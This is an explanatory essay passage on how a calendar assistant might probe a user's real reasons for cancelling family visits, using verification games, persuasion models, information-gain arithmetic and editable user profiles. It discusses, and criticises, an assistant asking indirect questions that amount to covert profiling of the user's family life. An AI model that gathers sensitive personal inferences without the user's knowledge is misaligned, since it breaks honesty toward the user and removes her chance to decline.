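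In other cases the listener should check at random. Suppose three facts would each support Mara's claim that she was busy: she stayed late on Friday, she opened the accounts on Sunday, and the deadline was on Monday. Each is equally likely to be true or false, and the claim is justified if at least two are true. If the listener accepts the claim on proof of either of the first two facts, the listener is wrong in 2 of the 8 possible cases, or 25%. The listener does better by asking Mara to name two facts and tossing a coin to decide which to check. She then always passes if at least two facts are true and passes half the time if only one is, so the error rate falls to 3/16, or about 19%.

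These rules already account for a speaker who tries to exploit them, so publishing them does no harm. Glazer and Rubinstein also show that, when there are two facts, the listener would have no reason to abandon the best rule after hearing the speaker. But the rules work only on facts that someone can check, and no one can check Mara's motive.

### Reasons chosen to fit the facts

Mara also knows most of what the assistant knows about her, so she can choose a reason that fits those facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, analyse this kind of persuasion, in which someone interprets facts that the listener already has. They assume that the listener adopts whichever explanation makes the known facts most likely, without allowing for the fact that the persuader saw those facts before choosing the explanation.

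In their example, an investor considers an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The chance of success, θ, was in fact the same each time, and before seeing the record the investor considers every value of θ equally likely. Counting all five companies, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is (3 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 57%. The entrepreneur suggests that things changed after the second failure, so that only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%.

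The false explanation also fits better. Under the true one, the record has probability

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60 ≈ 1.7%.

Under the false one, the failures and the successes have separate causes, so the probability is

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫₀¹ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 ≈ 8.3%.

An investor who judges an explanation by how well it fits the record will believe the entrepreneur. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that a longer record may not help, because it offers more places to claim that something changed. Plenty of evidence with only one interpretation does limit the persuader.

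An assistant could ask about two acts together, chosen so that no single flattering reason explains both. Suppose Mara cancelled on her father one Sunday in September, during the week she closes the books, but spent the Sunday of June's closing week at a garden show with her brother. The assistant could ask what made the difference. "Month-end work fills my Sundays" explains only the cancellation, and "Family comes first" explains only the garden show. The less flattering reason, "I dread quarrelling with Dad", explains both.

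Like the entrepreneur, Mara can say that September was different. The table gives invented probabilities for each act under each explanation. It also gives their product for each explanation, which measures how well that explanation fits the acts.

| Explanation | Cancels in September | Goes out in June | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-end work keeps her at home | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| She dreads quarrels with her father | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
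| September's accounts were heavier | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

An assistant that judged by fit would accept the heavier accounts. It should therefore choose two months in which the record shows she worked the same hours, which makes this explanation much less likely. It should also avoid pairing the visit with something urgent. If she had spent June helping her brother move house, she could truthfully say the move couldn't wait.

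"I needed a restful day" would still fit both acts, and it sounds better than admitting dread. But it implies that seeing her father isn't restful, so the assistant still learns something from it. Suppose that when the assistant asks about both acts together, 80% of busy people and 35% of avoiders still give work as the reason. If the assistant starts out thinking she is equally likely to be busy or avoiding, the answer gives it 0.16 bits of information on average, compared with 0.05 from asking about the visit alone and 0.12 from asking about the dentist alone.

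No experiment has yet provided real figures for the 35%, and the question has other weaknesses. People often do similar things for different reasons, so a person who can't reconcile two acts isn't necessarily hiding anything. Someone who has never thought about the difference may invent an explanation on the spot and then believe it. "You went out with your brother, so why not with your father?" also sounds like an accusation, even when the assistant asks it gently.

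### When people hide their aims in what they do

Mara could also change her behaviour to mislead the assistant. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) study how a radar could do this to a hostile target that is probing it. The radar chooses its signals within a secret power budget. The target varies the interference it sends, records the radar's responses, and looks for a budget under which every response would have been the best one available. The true budget normally passes this test by a comfortable margin.

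To hide its budget, the radar departs from it just enough that the true budget only narrowly passes the target's test. The target then has little reason to prefer the true budget to other candidates. In a simulation with 100 probes, more hiding required larger departures, but small ones were enough to make the target's estimate much less accurate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a version that hides the radar's goals instead of its budget.

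Mara could do something similar by visiting her father on one quiet Sunday in six. That would take her a single afternoon and spoil the test of later behaviour, which had looked promising. Few people would do this just to mislead a calendar assistant, though they might do it to mislead a spouse who reads the calendar.

The observer in the 2022 study doesn't suspect that the radar is hiding anything. Pattanayak and colleagues leave open what happens when the observer does know, and how to design probes that make the hiding fail. An assistant that asks about pairs of actions is attempting such a probe, but there is no theorem for how well it should work.

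### What goes wrong with indirect questions

People who understand how an assistant picks its questions can adapt their answers, as they can when one answer determines the next question. If Mara learns that the assistant asks about dentists to find out about fathers, the dentist becomes a sensitive subject too. Suppose 70% of avoiders then blame work for the moved appointment, up from 40%. The question now yields about 0.01 bits, less than asking about her father directly.

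Glazer and Rubinstein's random checks suggest a better approach than keeping the assistant's method secret. If the assistant draws some of its questions at random from everything Mara did that week, she can't tell from a question what it suspects, and she can't avoid the subject by behaving in a particular way. But when the assistant has a good model of her, random questions are less informative on average than ones the assistant chooses.

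When it doesn't, they may have no drawback. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, argue that methods for choosing the most informative question rely on assumptions about people's preferences that moral judgements may violate. When they simulated such violations, these methods sometimes did no better than asking questions at random, or did worse. The warning applies to Mara because what someone owes a difficult father is a moral question.

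A more serious objection is that indirect questions can amount to covert profiling. Mara thinks she is talking about a dentist, while the assistant is gathering evidence about her family. The assistant never asked about her father, so she had no chance to decline. If she finds out, she will have reason to be guarded about haircuts and deliveries as well, and the assistant will no longer have honest answers to compare her other answers with.

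The assistant can reduce this problem by stating its purpose: "I'm trying to work out how busy that week was, so that I know whether to suggest another Sunday." If it would be embarrassed to explain a question, it probably shouldn't ask it. Stating the purpose will make some people more careful. If it raised the share of avoiders who blame work from 40% to 50%, the dentist question would be worth 0.07 bits, still more than the 0.05 from asking about the visit. Even with its purpose stated, the dentist question would remain the better choice until that share reached about 56%.

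The arithmetic can also lead an assistant away from asking about the actions that matter most. *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* advises test designers who want to prevent faking to look first at statements with the lowest social desirability. That is sensible for a personality test, because many statements measure the same trait and the designer can leave out the ones that tempt people to fake. But no other action can stand in for Mara's visits to her father.

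The example above hid this difficulty by treating work and avoidance as alternatives. Suppose she was busy and would have stayed away anyway, and call this B. She would blame work for the dentist 80% of the time under B, exactly as under W. If W, A and B start at one-third each, hearing "work" about the dentist gives

- W: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.4
- A: 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2
- B: 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.4.

The chance that she didn't want to go has fallen only from 67% to 60%. More questions about that week's errands could eventually rule out A, but W and B would always be equally likely, so the assistant would learn a lot about her workload without learning whether to offer a new date.

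Information gain counts every bit equally, so the assistant should weight each question by how much the answer could change what it does. A user's motivated answer about her father may be more useful than several honest answers about appointments if it keeps the assistant from making one painful suggestion. Sometimes the assistant should ask the sensitive question plainly, explain how it will use the answer, and accept that the reply will be weak evidence.

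### Letting people correct the model

The assistant could show Mara its person-model instead of trying to work out the truth through questions. If it displays "May be avoiding visits to her father", she can delete, change or keep the line. She sees the inference before it affects her, which addresses the objection about covert profiling. She can also correct simple misreadings that even a clever question would not uncover. Monteiro and colleagues interviewed ChatGPT users, some of whom wanted to correct inferences this way.

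However, a correction is also an answer, and the person giving it knows exactly what it will do. Suppose 95% of people delete the line when it is false and 70% delete it when it is true. Starting from 50/50, a deletion raises W only to 0.58. If the person reads the line and leaves it in place, W falls to 0.14, but many people never open such a page. On these figures, showing the line gives about 0.09 bits of information, which is between the amounts for the direct question about the visit and the question about the dentist.

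The display can also do harm that a question wouldn't. Mara's husband may see the line, or Mara may believe it because it sounds confident, as one participant in Yun and colleagues' study seems to have done. A page of inferences about her motives would also tempt her to make them more flattering, and the assistant would then have a flattering description that she has approved.

An editable page works better for setting what the assistant does than for recording why Mara acts. It could show a setting such as "After a cancelled visit: suggest a new date, ask first, or do nothing". She can choose "do nothing" without explaining herself, and the assistant should store her choice as an instruction, not as evidence about her father. It then has much less need to know whether she was busy or avoiding him, and can ask about other things.
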